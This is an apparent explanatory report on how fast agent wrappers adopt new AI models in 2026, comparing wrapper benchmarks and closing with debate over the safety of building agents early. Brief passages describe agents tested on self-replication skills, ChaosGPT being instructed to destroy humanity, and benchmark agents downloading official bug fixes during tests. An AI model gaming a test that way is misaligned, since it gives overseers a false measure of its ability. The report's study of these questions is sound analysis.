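Suppose an agent has a tool called read_file, which needs a file's location. A model trained on tool calls will reply with the tool's name and a location such as README.md. Any other model trained this way can do the same, so the code that opens the file doesn't have to change.

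Other developers added similar features, and agents now depend on them. OpenAI lists function calling among Astra's features, along with ready-made tools for searching the web, running commands, editing files and operating a computer.

### What a gateway translates

Developers still use different formats for the same exchange. These are some of the differences between OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which many other companies also accept, and Anthropic's Messages format:

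| Part of the exchange | OpenAI's Chat Completions | Anthropic's Messages |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | A message at the start of the conversation | A separate field called "system" |
| What a tool accepts | A field called "parameters" | A field called "input_schema" |
| The model's request for a tool | An entry in a list called "tool_calls" | A block of type "tool_use" |
| The tool's result | A message with the role "tool" | A "tool_result" block in the user's next message |

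A gateway is a program that converts one format to another. Suppose a programmer wants to run Claude in an agent written for OpenAI's format. The agent sends its usual request to the gateway, which moves the instructions, renames the fields and forwards the request to Anthropic. When Claude's reply contains a tool call, the gateway converts the reply into OpenAI's format, so the agent's code never has to handle Anthropic's format.

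Software written for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models can also use a gateway with little change. Vercel, a web-hosting company, lets programmers call Astra through its gateway in Anthropic's format or either of OpenAI's two main formats. They only have to change the base URL, the web address to which their software sends requests.

Format changes can also break an agent that has worked for years. According to OpenAI's developer changelog, Astra accepts tool calls only in the newer Responses format, so an agent that sends tools in the older Chat Completions format would fail if its owner changed only the model's name. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, converts such requests automatically. OpenAI had also shut down a third format, the Assistants API, eight days before it announced Astra. Owners whose agents still relied on that format had to rewrite some code before switching to Astra.

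### The line that changes

A LiteLLM user chooses models in a short configuration file. With "assistant" as an invented label, the entry for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, looks like this:

```
model_list:
  - model_name: assistant
    litellm_params:
      model: openai/gpt-5.6-sol
      api_key: os.environ/OPENAI_API_KEY
```

To move to Astra, the user edits the fourth line:

```
      model: openai/gpt-6-astra
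```

The agent still calls "assistant" and gets the new model. Switching to another company's model takes one more edit, because the last line must point to a different key. For Claude Opus 4.6, *Day 0 Support* (Kankute, Jaff and Dholakia) puts "anthropic/claude-opus-4-6" on the model line and Anthropic's key below it.

An agent that connects to OpenAI directly also has a setting for the model's name. Some agents accept names that their developers have not yet added to the catalogue. OpenClaw had a fallback for such names by February 2026. Its developers had to fix a bug that listed a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, as missing even though OpenClaw could run it. Users may therefore be able to run a model before a wrapper's release notes first mention it.

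### GPT-6 Astra's first week

OpenAI gave two different accounts of when programmers could use Astra. It announced on 3 September that the model was going to a limited set of organisations that day and would reach the API "over the coming days", but its changelog lists the API release under 3 September.

The best date for Astra's release on the open API is 4 September, although some accounts may have had access a day earlier. Willison (2026) had not yet been able to try the model on the evening of 3 September. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) reports that he got access the following afternoon. The hosting company Netlify also began offering Astra to its customers on 4 September, according to its post *GPT-6 Astra now available in AI Gateway and Agent Runners* (2026). Amazon's cloud service followed on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6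 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

Some tools added support for Astra before the API opened. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a notice with the configuration lines for Astra, was online by 3 September and advised users to check whether their OpenAI accounts had access yet.

The support was also incomplete. LiteLLM's code recognised OpenAI's reasoning models by names beginning with "gpt-5", but Astra's name begins with "gpt-6". Older versions therefore sent Astra a reply-length setting under an outdated name and a randomness setting, both of which OpenAI rejects for this model. LiteLLM planned to include a fix in a test version that Saturday, 5 September. Until then, users could avoid the error by renaming the first setting and leaving out the second. LiteLLM had needed no update for GPT-5.6 in July because that model's name fitted the pattern.

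Devin also had Astra before the API opened to everyone. OpenAI's announcement quotes Silas Alberti of Cognition, who said Cognition was adding the model to Devin's wrapper on launch day. Alberti also reported record results on Cognition's internal test, so Cognition must have had the model before the launch. The quotation is good evidence that Devin and Astra were connected early, but weaker evidence of how well they worked together, since OpenAI chose it to promote the model.

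OpenClaw had no such launch-day announcement. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, the new version accepted text and images for Astra "for accounts with access" and, on connections that allowed it, let users correct the model while it was still working. OpenAI had added that ability to its API only on 3 September, so OpenClaw's developers had connected the new model and adopted a new API feature within three days. Astra was a small part of this version, which contained more than 1,200 sets of code changes from 232 contributors and also added Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

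### Other releases in 2026

Agents had been adding models this quickly since at least February. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, added Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, the day Anthropic released it. OpenClaw added it two days later, in a version that also added OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, according to HEAL Security (2026). When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, OpenClaw supported it the same day, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw AI Framework v2026.2.17 Adds Anthropic Claude Support*.

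The table leaves out LiteLLM because it is a gateway, which is part of the route to an agent rather than an agent. A negative number means the wrapper was ready before the API opened to everyone.

| Model | Announced | Open API | Wrapper release | Days from announcement | Days from open API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 5 February | Zed, 5 February | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 5 February | OpenClaw, 7 February | 2 | 2 |
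| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | 17 February | OpenClaw, 17 February | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | OpenClaw test version, by 2 July | 6 or fewer | −7 or earlier |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | OpenClaw stable version, 13 July | 17 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About 1 September | About 1 September | OpenClaw, by 3 September | Probably 3 or fewer | Probably 3 or fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 September | Devin, 3 September | 0 | −1 |
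| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 September | Netlify's Agent Runners, 4 September | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 September | OpenClaw, by 6 September | 3 or fewer | 2 or fewer |

The row for Fable 5.1 is the least certain. OpenClaw supported the model by 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that day that Anthropic had announced an update to its leading model that week.

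These projects are popular and have many contributors, so they are probably faster than most. They did not clearly get faster during 2026, but their lags were already two days or less in February, which left little room for improvement.

An OpenAI employee helped give OpenClaw, an outside agent, early support for GPT-5.6. OpenClaw's *2026.7.1 beta.1* (2026) credits the change to an account called "steipete-oai". The account almost certainly belongs to Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, who uses the name "steipete" and had joined OpenAI in February. The stable version that most people would install came four days after the API opened (OpenClaw, 2026).

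Amplifying's *OpenClaw*, an entry in an index of agents, reports that the project's non-profit foundation began operating with the next version, 2026.7.2. The project may be formally independent of OpenAI while its founder, an OpenAI employee, still contributes code.

### Partners who start before the release

A developer can reduce the lag to zero or less for a chosen company by giving it early access to the model. In Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026), Pietro Schirano, head of the start-up MagicPath AI, said he had tested GPT-5.6 "for months". The article was published the day before the model became generally available. OpenAI had announced a limited preview only 12 days earlier, so Schirano's access began well before the public knew anyone had the model.

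Developers can also lose early access before a model is released. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, told followers that GPT-5.6 Sol was so good at operating a computer that he had used that ability a hundred times more. He then lost access to the model. A company in that position can have a finished integration but be unable to run it with the new model until release day.

Both men were praising the model in public, and OpenAI's announcement of Astra also quotes favourable early reports from a law-software company and a trading firm. A developer has little reason to publicise partners who tried a model and couldn't make it work. The known cases are good evidence that early access can remove the lag, but they do not show how often it does.

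Such partnerships are older than the current agents. Microsoft had been running its Bing chatbot on GPT-4 for about five weeks when OpenAI announced the model in March 2023.

Some people without any partnership use a new model before its API opens. In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, and for paying ChatGPT subscribers, but not yet in the API. According to daily.dev, outside agents such as OpenCode and Pi could use the model by sending requests through a user's Codex subscription. The PM Archive's *Simon Willison's Newsletter* (2026) describes how Willison had Claude Code study Codex's public source code to find where Codex kept its login details, then used the result to connect his own tool.

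OpenAI had approved of this. Its employee Romain Huet had said the company wanted people to use Codex and their subscriptions wherever they liked, including in Claude Code, a direct competitor. Counting from the open API would therefore give these tools a negative lag for GPT-5.5, even though any subscriber could have used them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code

In a July 2026 demonstration that followed Huet's suggestion literally, GPT-5.6 Sol worked inside Claude Code. OpenAI's model chose the commands, and Anthropic's wrapper ran them and returned the results.

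A gateway can make this combination work without any change to Claude Code. Claude Code sends requests in Anthropic's format to an address that the user can set. If the user enters the address of a gateway that accepts this format, the gateway can convert each request and pass it to OpenAI. Claude Code receives replies that look as though they came from a Claude model.

GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore start with a wrapper that Anthropic had been improving for more than 16 months. But Anthropic had written the wrapper's instructions and tools with Claude in mind, and showing that another model runs in it does not test how well that model works there.

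Pairing Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Sol also makes it harder to say who built what. Claude Code is a first-party wrapper when it runs Claude, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it is a third-party wrapper, and an outsider who connects them has made neither the model nor the agent.

### OpenAI's agent loop as a service

OpenAI released a public trial version of its Agents API on 10 September 2026, a week after announcing Astra. Until then, OpenAI's API had mainly supplied the model and some tools, and programmers had to provide the rest of the agent. Now they can rent the software that runs Codex. OpenAI runs the agent loop, shortens long conversations and restarts work after a failure. The programmer adds instructions and tools, and chooses whether commands run in a sandbox on OpenAI's servers or elsewhere.

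OpenAI quickly added abilities that outsiders had once built for themselves:

- On 29 September, agents gained the use of a browser on OpenAI's servers. The programmer's own software handles logins and decides which websites the agent may visit.
- On 23 October, programmers could schedule one-off or repeated tasks, and could let an agent schedule its own follow-up work.
- On 30 October, programmers could have a model approve or refuse the agent's requests to use tools, in place of a person.

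Suppose a travel company uses this service to build an agent that books hotels. The company writes a tool that charges the customer's card, and OpenAI supplies everything else. If the agent counts as a third-party wrapper, its copying lag for scheduled tasks is zero, because the company gets that feature the day OpenAI releases it. If it counts as a first-party wrapper, the record omits the company, even though the company's tool lets the agent spend money.

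It makes sense to date each affordance separately and credit whoever connected it. In this example, OpenAI added the schedule and the travel company added the payments. The same approach works for the open-source version of Codex, which outsiders could already modify. The Agents API mainly saves them from having to run servers and isolate the agent.

### Waiting lists, previews and withheld abilities

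This only helps programmers who have access to the model. OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-4's API lasted until 6 July 2023, 114 days after the announcement. In 2026 the equivalent wait was 13 days for GPT-5.6 and about one day for Astra.

Access during the wait was more restricted in 2026, though. Anyone could join the waitlist for GPT-4, and OpenAI invited more programmers as its computing capacity allowed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI chose a small group of partners and shared their names with the US government, which had asked for the limited preview. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and developers. An independent programmer had some chance of getting API access to GPT-4 in its first two weeks, but almost no chance with GPT-5.6.

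A government can also reverse a release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* reports that Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launching them, and was still negotiating with the US government in late June. Someone whose agent used Fable 5 would have had to return to an older model or try another company's. Interchangeable models make that switch easier, but the agent would still lose any abilities that only Fable 5 had.

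The intervals in the table leave out any delay before a model's announcement. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The lag of one to three days began only after those tests. If OpenAI had announced Astra before testing it, the measured lag for the same agents would have been much longer.

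The longest waits are now for particular abilities. The version of Astra that OpenAI released in September refuses to write working demonstrations of how to exploit a security flaw, even when someone connects it to an agent. On 5 November, 63 days after announcing Astra, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which can reproduce such flaws in authorised tests, to its API, but only for users approved through its Daybreak programme. GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, has been open only to approved organisations since 30 October. Everyone else is still waiting for both models, with no end date yet.

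## How long it takes before a wrapper works well

A wrapper can support a new model on release day and still fail at most of the tasks people give it. AutoGPT and similar tools caught on within weeks of GPT-4's release, before they worked well. Outsiders took about a year to build a wrapper that let GPT-4 fix even a tenth of a set of real software bugs.

By 2026, strong models often performed about equally well in different established wrappers, at least on programming tasks. The choice of wrapper could still make a large difference for weaker models.

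### AutoGPT's first results

In April 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the wrapper had accomplished "Nothing, absolutely nothing", though he added that this was not quite fair, because some users had found it quicker than GPT-4 or Bing alone for market research. Otherwise it tended to stray from the task, get stuck in loops and leave work half finished. Most of the successes people reported were tasks GPT-4 or Bing could already do, with AutoGPT saving the user some prompting.

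Mowshowitz had no proper access to GPT-4's API and based his assessment on other people's reports, not his own tests. His best evidence was that few users had results to show, though many were posting excitedly about the program. He expected much better versions within two weeks because nobody had yet tried the obvious fixes.

Researchers who tested agents that year found similar limits. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes one such test, by Kinniment and colleagues. They tested four agents on skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep running without help. The agents could usually do the easiest tasks, such as searching files for a password, but none could do the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

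### GPT-4 and real software bugs

SWE-bench is a test made from 2,294 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) in 12 popular Python projects. To resolve an issue, an agent has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests.

In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, *SWE-bench* (2023) reported that GPT-4 resolved 1.74% of issues. The researchers gave the model exactly the files that needed changing, which is more help than retrieval usually provides, but they gave it no tools. It read the issue and the files and wrote a patch, a list of changes to the code. About two-thirds of its patches were too malformed to apply. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4 on a random quarter of the issues, so 1.74% is about ten issues.

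*MAGIS* (March 2024) describes a wrapper that divides the work among several copies of GPT-4. It resolved 13.94% of the same quarter of the issues, about 80 in all. MAGIS could also read people's comments on an issue, so dividing the work may not explain the whole gain.

Two months later, *SWE-agent* (2024) reported that its wrapper resolved 12.47% of the full set. The wrapper gives one model simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and lets it run the code. It used GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, after the first SWE-bench results. The newer model does not explain the higher score, because it resolved only 1.31% with simple retrieval.

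| Published | Set-up | Issues resolved | Months since GPT-4's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4, given the right files | 1.74% of a random quarter | 7 |
| March 2024 | GPT-4 in MAGIS | 13.94% of the same quarter | 12 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent | 12.47% of all issues | 14 (6 since GPT-4 Turbo) |

If the required success rate is 10%, GPT-4 took at most 12 months to reach useful performance. None of these wrappers reached 20%. Few people would call an agent useful if it failed at nearly nine in ten issues, but GPT-4 resolved eight times as many issues with a better wrapper, which shows how much of its ability had gone unused.

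SWE-bench also did not exist for the first seven of the 12 months, so someone might have built an equally good wrapper in the summer of 2023 without any way to prove it. MAGIS appeared between five and six months after the test's publication.

### Wrappers measured in training compute

An eightfold improvement on SWE-bench is hard to compare with ten extra points on a mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute (the calculation used to train it) to match an improvement made after training.

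Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, and a wrapper raises its score to 55%. If a model without the wrapper would need training compute C′ to reach 55%, the gain from the wrapper is C′/C. If C′ is five times C, the wrapper is worth a fivefold increase in training compute on that test, though perhaps not on others.

One of their estimates is for LATS, an agent that writes several solutions to a problem, tests them and continues from the most promising. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. But LATS used up to 80 times the computation of a single answer, because it explored up to eight levels with five attempts at each and called the model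 twice per attempt (8 × 5 × 2).

Most agents are harder to score this way because they do things that no model can do alone. A model that only produces text cannot browse a website, however long its developer trains it, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. HumanEval avoids this problem because a model can write a short function without tools.

Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent with another instead, but they had little data. Their one attempt used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. LATS scored 71 and the older ReAct method 32, a difference of 39 points. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, with ten times the compute, had added 15 points. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the 39-point difference is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If it adds 20 points, the multiple is about 90. Davidson and colleagues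 called their estimate very uncertain because they had only two models to estimate the trend from.

### Developers' wrappers against outsiders'

By 2026, many comparisons between agents kept the model the same while changing the wrapper. These tests can show whether outsiders have to catch up with the developer. A developer can design its wrapper around its own model and train the model on the wrapper's tools, so one might expect its combination to perform best.

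*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found no such advantage on average. The study tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's wrapper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's, and both models in deepagents, a wrapper that works with many companies' models. Each combination attempted the same 80 programming tasks twice. Most of the tasks came from private company code and the rest from contests held after the models' training data ended, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers.

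Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's wrapper and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's wrapper and 54.4% in deepagents. There were too few tasks to show that the wrappers are equally good. For Opus 4.8, the results are consistent with anything from a 10-point lead for deepagents to a 7.5-point lead for Anthropic's wrapper.

The average for Opus 4.8 also combines two opposite results. Anthropic's wrapper was 9 points behind on the 61 tasks from company code and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If it holds, the mix of work determines whether the developer's wrapper is better.

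The wrappers also differed in speed. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded the code written so far. Opus 4.8 reached that limit in 32 of 160 runs with deepagents, but only once with Anthropic's wrapper. In 11 of those 32 runs, the agent was still working even though its code was already correct.

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, found larger advantages for developers' wrappers when agents had to train small language models. Each agent had ten hours on one powerful chip to improve a small model's score on a particular test. The models trained by GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 when it ran in OpenAI's Codex and 7.7 when it ran in OpenCode, compared with 7.5 before training.

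The other results were closer. Gemini 3 Pro scored 18.1 in Google's wrapper and 14.9 in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 in Claude Code and 17.3 in OpenCode. Rank and colleagues ran the developers' wrappers three times but OpenCode only once for these three models. Gemini 3 Pro's repeated runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so its 3.2-point gap could be chance. The 12-point gap for GPT-5.1 Codex Max is much harder to explain that way. OpenCode did work well with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 21.6 in it, the second-best result in the study.

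Later studies had equally mixed results. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 combinations of model, wrapper and test. Claude did best in Claude Code on two of three sets of tasks, but OpenHands was better on the third. GPT never got its highest score in Codex. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents build and improve other agents, both developers' wrappers beat the researchers' own on average, though the developers' wrappers may have spent more on each attempt.

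*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol inside Claude Code, the pairing from the July demonstration. On 274 tasks such as cleaning sales data and updating business records, the model scored 71.6 out of 100 in Claude Code, compared with 69.8 in OpenAI's own Codex. It scored highest in OpenClaw, with 73.1. The model attempted each task only once in each wrapper, so a second run could change the order, but there is no sign that it needed OpenAI's wrapper.

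### What happens when nobody changes the wrapper

An agent rarely gets exactly the same score twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used this variation as a yardstick. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs unchanged.

On the 45 hardest bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench issues, rerunning the same wrapper changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching wrappers also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. No wrapper was consistently best across the seven models.

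Claude Code, Anthropic's wrapper, was most likely to stand out with Claude Opus 5.5, because all three wrappers could connect to that model in Anthropic's own format. The model solved 95.1% of 391 easier bugs in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool for running commands. Any advantage for Claude Code was therefore small, though with scores this high, a better wrapper could not have improved the results much.

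The comparisons that include a developer's own wrapper look like this. Scores are comparable within a row but not between studies.

| Study | Model | Developer's wrapper | Outside wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | deepagents, 50.0% |
| Arjmandi | GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | deepagents, 54.4% |
| Rank and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 | OpenCode, 7.7 |
| Rank and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | OpenCode, 14.9 |
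| Rank and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | OpenCode, 17.3 |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.8 | OpenClaw, 73.1 |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | OpenCode, 93.4% |

### Gaps of 24 and 39 points

Some tests nevertheless found very large differences between wrappers. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran seven wrappers with three models on 350 software issues, three times each. With Qwen 3.6-flash, Hermes Agent resolved 62.8% of the issues and GenericAgent 38.5%, a gap of 24.3 points. (*Doc2Harness* (2026) quotes a gap of 27.4 points, apparently from an earlier version of the same paper.) In Yao and colleagues' test, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

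Both of these extreme results come from relatively weak models. For each of the other two models in Zheng and colleagues' test, the best and worst wrappers were 10.2 points apart. For the other nine models in Yao and colleagues' test, the gap ranged from 5.0 to 9.5 points, and models with higher average scores generally varied less from wrapper to wrapper. Arjmandi's two main models, by contrast, were among the strongest available.

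The size of the gap also depends on which wrappers are included. GenericAgent did worst with all three models, but running all 350 issues with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $12 in GenericAgent, compared with $36 in Hermes. Without GenericAgent and another wrapper derived from it, the gap for Qwen 3.6-flash falls from 24.3 points to 10.3, and the gaps for the other two models fall to 4.4 and 5.6.

Comparing the best of seven wrappers with the worst also exaggerates the differences. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which repeated runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points. If seven identical wrappers had normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best and worst would be about 4 points apart on average after one run each. Chance could account for much of a 5-point gap in a single round of tests, but not for a gap of 24 or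 39 points.

Some large gaps between wrappers have a specific cause. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two wrappers. The model's replies often hit a length limit. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. This happened in 34 OpenCode runs, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest bugs, however, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

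A poor interface between an agent and a test can lower scores even more. Zheng and colleagues first had OpenClaw, running the model GLM 5.1, write out its changes as a patch. It resolved 19.3% of issues, and 69.1% of its patches could not be applied. When they let it edit the files directly and had their own software produce the patch, the same model and wrapper resolved 71.2%. GPT-4 had the same problem on SWE-bench in 2023, so part of its low score probably came from difficulty writing patches rather than difficulty fixing bugs.

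Wrappers also matter more when the model can read only a little text at a time. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one wrapper. The first kept the whole conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The second version fixed 72 of 169 bugs, up from 43 with the first. Most frontier models in 2026 could read far more than 20,480 tokens, which leaves less for such a wrapper to fix.

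Wrappers with similar scores may differ widely in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test of Claude Opus 4.5 on command-line tasks. The model scored 52.1% in one wrapper and 57.8% in another, but the lower-scoring wrapper sent it about 65 times as much text. Outsiders who have matched a developer's success rate may still have a lot of work to do to reduce costs.

### Training in place of elaborate wrappers

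In 2023 a wrapper had to make up for a model's poor planning. BabyAGI kept a to-do list for the model, and LATS selected which solution to develop next. Developers have since trained models to use tools and work through long tasks, so a model may now do much of this planning itself.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested this on machine-learning competitions. An agent had 24 hours on one chip to build a model that made good predictions from the competition's data, and its result was ranked against those of the human entrants. Four elaborate wrappers organised the work with search methods or teams of agents. The researchers' simple alternative, Malena, gave one agent some basic tools and told it to carry on whenever it stopped.

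With the same strong model and the same time, Malena matched or beat all four. Making Malena more complex did not help either. On a set of 14 competitions, it did well enough for a medal in 55.7% of cases. That fell to 45.2% when the researchers encouraged it to delegate work to other agents, and to 33.3% with three agents working in parallel and sending each other messages.

One part of the wrapper, the tools, did make a large difference. Models did much better when they could open files, run code and see the errors than when they had to write a complete program in a chat. Training therefore replaced some of the instructions about when and how to use the tools, but not the tools themselves.

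Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, was an exception. On average, it did better in one of the elaborate wrappers than in Malena, although the difference was uncertain. Brilliantov and colleagues concluded that training for agent work substitutes for hand-built wrappers as models improve. This is plausible, but they compared existing models, which differed in many ways besides this training. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, only one of them on agent work, and run both in each wrapper.

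Such training can also make a model dependent on one wrapper. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who trained models on recordings of one wrapper in use. The models scored as much as 29 points lower in a different wrapper. This could help explain why GPT-5.1 Codex Max did so badly in OpenCode, though Rank and colleagues did not test this.

### Time to useful performance in 2026

For a strong model and an ordinary programming task, a good enough wrapper may now exist before the model does. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest bugs, each of which would take a person at least an hour. It fixed 35 or 36 in a recent version of Claude Code, and within one bug of that in a version from a year earlier, which was older than Opus 5. If useful performance means fixing 75% of these bugs, Opus 5 could reach it with a wrapper that already existed, so the delay was zero.

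Improving a wrapper after a model's release may also add little. Liu and Han cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who ran one model in 35 successive releases of a wrapper. Scores did not rise significantly, while token use nearly doubled. But outsiders working with GPT-4 raised the score on one set of issues from 1.74% to 13.94% over a year.

The drop from 12 months to zero exaggerates the change, because the two figures come from different selections of bugs and different success rates. The bugs and their fixes have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. When Liu and Han first gave agents running DeepSeek and Qwen models access to the internet, the agents downloaded the official fix in 71% of runs. Liu and Han discarded those results and cut off internet access.

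Arjmandi's tasks are better evidence that the improvement is real, because the company code was private and the contest problems were new. In a first run on all 256 tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 54.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 58.2%, each in its own developer's wrapper. The later comparison with deepagents suggests that a general-purpose wrapper built by outsiders can do about as well.

Wrappers for programming therefore probably take much less time to work well than they used to. The size of the fall is uncertain because none of these researchers followed a model from its release to its first good score. The fall is due more to better models than to outsiders working faster, because an old wrapper worked with Opus 5 without anyone having to improve it.

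Outsiders may still find large improvements for weaker models long after release. Lewis's changes to one wrapper also helped three other models, without being adjusted for each one.

Agents also fall short on other kinds of work. Across all ten models and seven wrappers in Yao and colleagues' test, agents earned at least 80% of the credit on 51% of the general tasks but completed only 26% in full. In one task, an agent missed a valid document, recorded it as missing and sent its owner an unnecessary reminder. It then checked its own files and found nothing wrong. If useful performance means finishing at least half of such tasks without a mistake, these agents have not reached it on average, so the time from release to useful performance is still growing.

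## What a short lag means for safety testing and gradual deployment

A developer tests a model before release, but outsiders connect it to their agents afterwards, sometimes on the same day. One argument for that speed, made in 2023, is that early agents are weak enough to learn from safely. An argument against it from the same year is that outsiders give a model abilities its developer never tested.

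The arguments for and against speed can both be right, because the argument for it concerns the years between weak models and strong ones, while the argument against it concerns the months between one safety test and the next.

### The case for building agents early

Within weeks of AutoGPT's launch, Mowshowitz wrote that he had become more confident that the rush to build agents was a good thing. His argument runs like this:

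1. Outsiders will turn models into agents, whatever anyone asks of them.
2. A weak model does less harm as an agent than a strong one.
3. Trouble with weak agents warns people and gives them a chance to correct mistakes.
4. It is therefore better to build agents on each model as it arrives than to let an agent overhang grow and then face highly capable agents all at once.

Mowshowitz's "Plan A" was to have AIs that are not agents, but he thought people had already ruled it out by wrapping code around models to turn them into agents. Someone had even used AutoGPT's approach to make ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. But even if outsiders are bound to build agents eventually, a developer can delay them by limiting who can use its API. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from most programmers for 13 days and could have waited longer. A developer loses that option only when anyone can download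 the model.

The claim that weak models do less harm is convincing for the worst cases. ChaosGPT, for example, made no progress toward its goal. The claim is less convincing for everyday accidents, because a weak model with the same access may make more mistakes. In a computer-use safety test that OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed far more often than the stronger GPT-6 Astra. The damage also depends on what the agent can reach, and even a weak model can delete the wrong folder.

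Mowshowitz hoped that weak agents would set off "fire alarms", events worrying enough to make people act. But weak agents can also reassure people, and at least one commentator became less worried about GPT-4 and its successors after watching ChaosGPT. Mowshowitz therefore asked people to state in advance what would alarm them. One candidate was an agent that could make a profit on its own, without a low ceiling on its earnings. If nobody commits to such a test beforehand, people can dismiss each new ability as unremarkable.

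An overhang can be large even when the lag is short. AutoGPT appeared soon after GPT-4 but worked badly, so most of GPT-4's ability as an agent remained unused. The time until agents become useful is a better measure of how quickly people use up an overhang than the time until the first agent appears.

### Half a day back for each day gained

Paul Christiano made a related argument in the summer of 2023. His non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, was testing GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities, and he wanted its testers to publish more about what agents could and could not do. Publishing more might help other people build better agents, so he had to consider how bad faster progress would be.

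Christiano argued that if companies spend billions on bigger models but only millions on agents, cheap ways to improve agents will accumulate, and companies will rush to use them once there is more money in it. Making some of those improvements now leaves fewer for later. He guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day now, slower progress later would offset half a day of that, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

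Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more useful the later time is. If speeding up by one day now returns c days later, and each later day is v times as valuable as a day now, the total value of the time available changes by cv − 1. Christiano thought a later day was probably worth twice as much for technical safety work, because researchers would be studying systems closer to the dangerous ones.

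- With c = 0.5 and v = 2, the gain and the loss cancel out.
- With c = 0.9, there is a net gain worth 0.8 of a present day.
- With c = 0, the whole day is lost, however valuable later days are.

Christiano expected the value of time for policy work to rise by more than that. If a later day is worth four present ones, losing a day now and getting half a day back later is a net gain of one present day.

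He called himself ambivalent about improving agents, which fits the result for his central guesses. He tentatively thought improvements were good on balance, but he would strongly discourage anyone from working on them for the sake of safety, because other researchers were already looking for them and one more person would make little difference.

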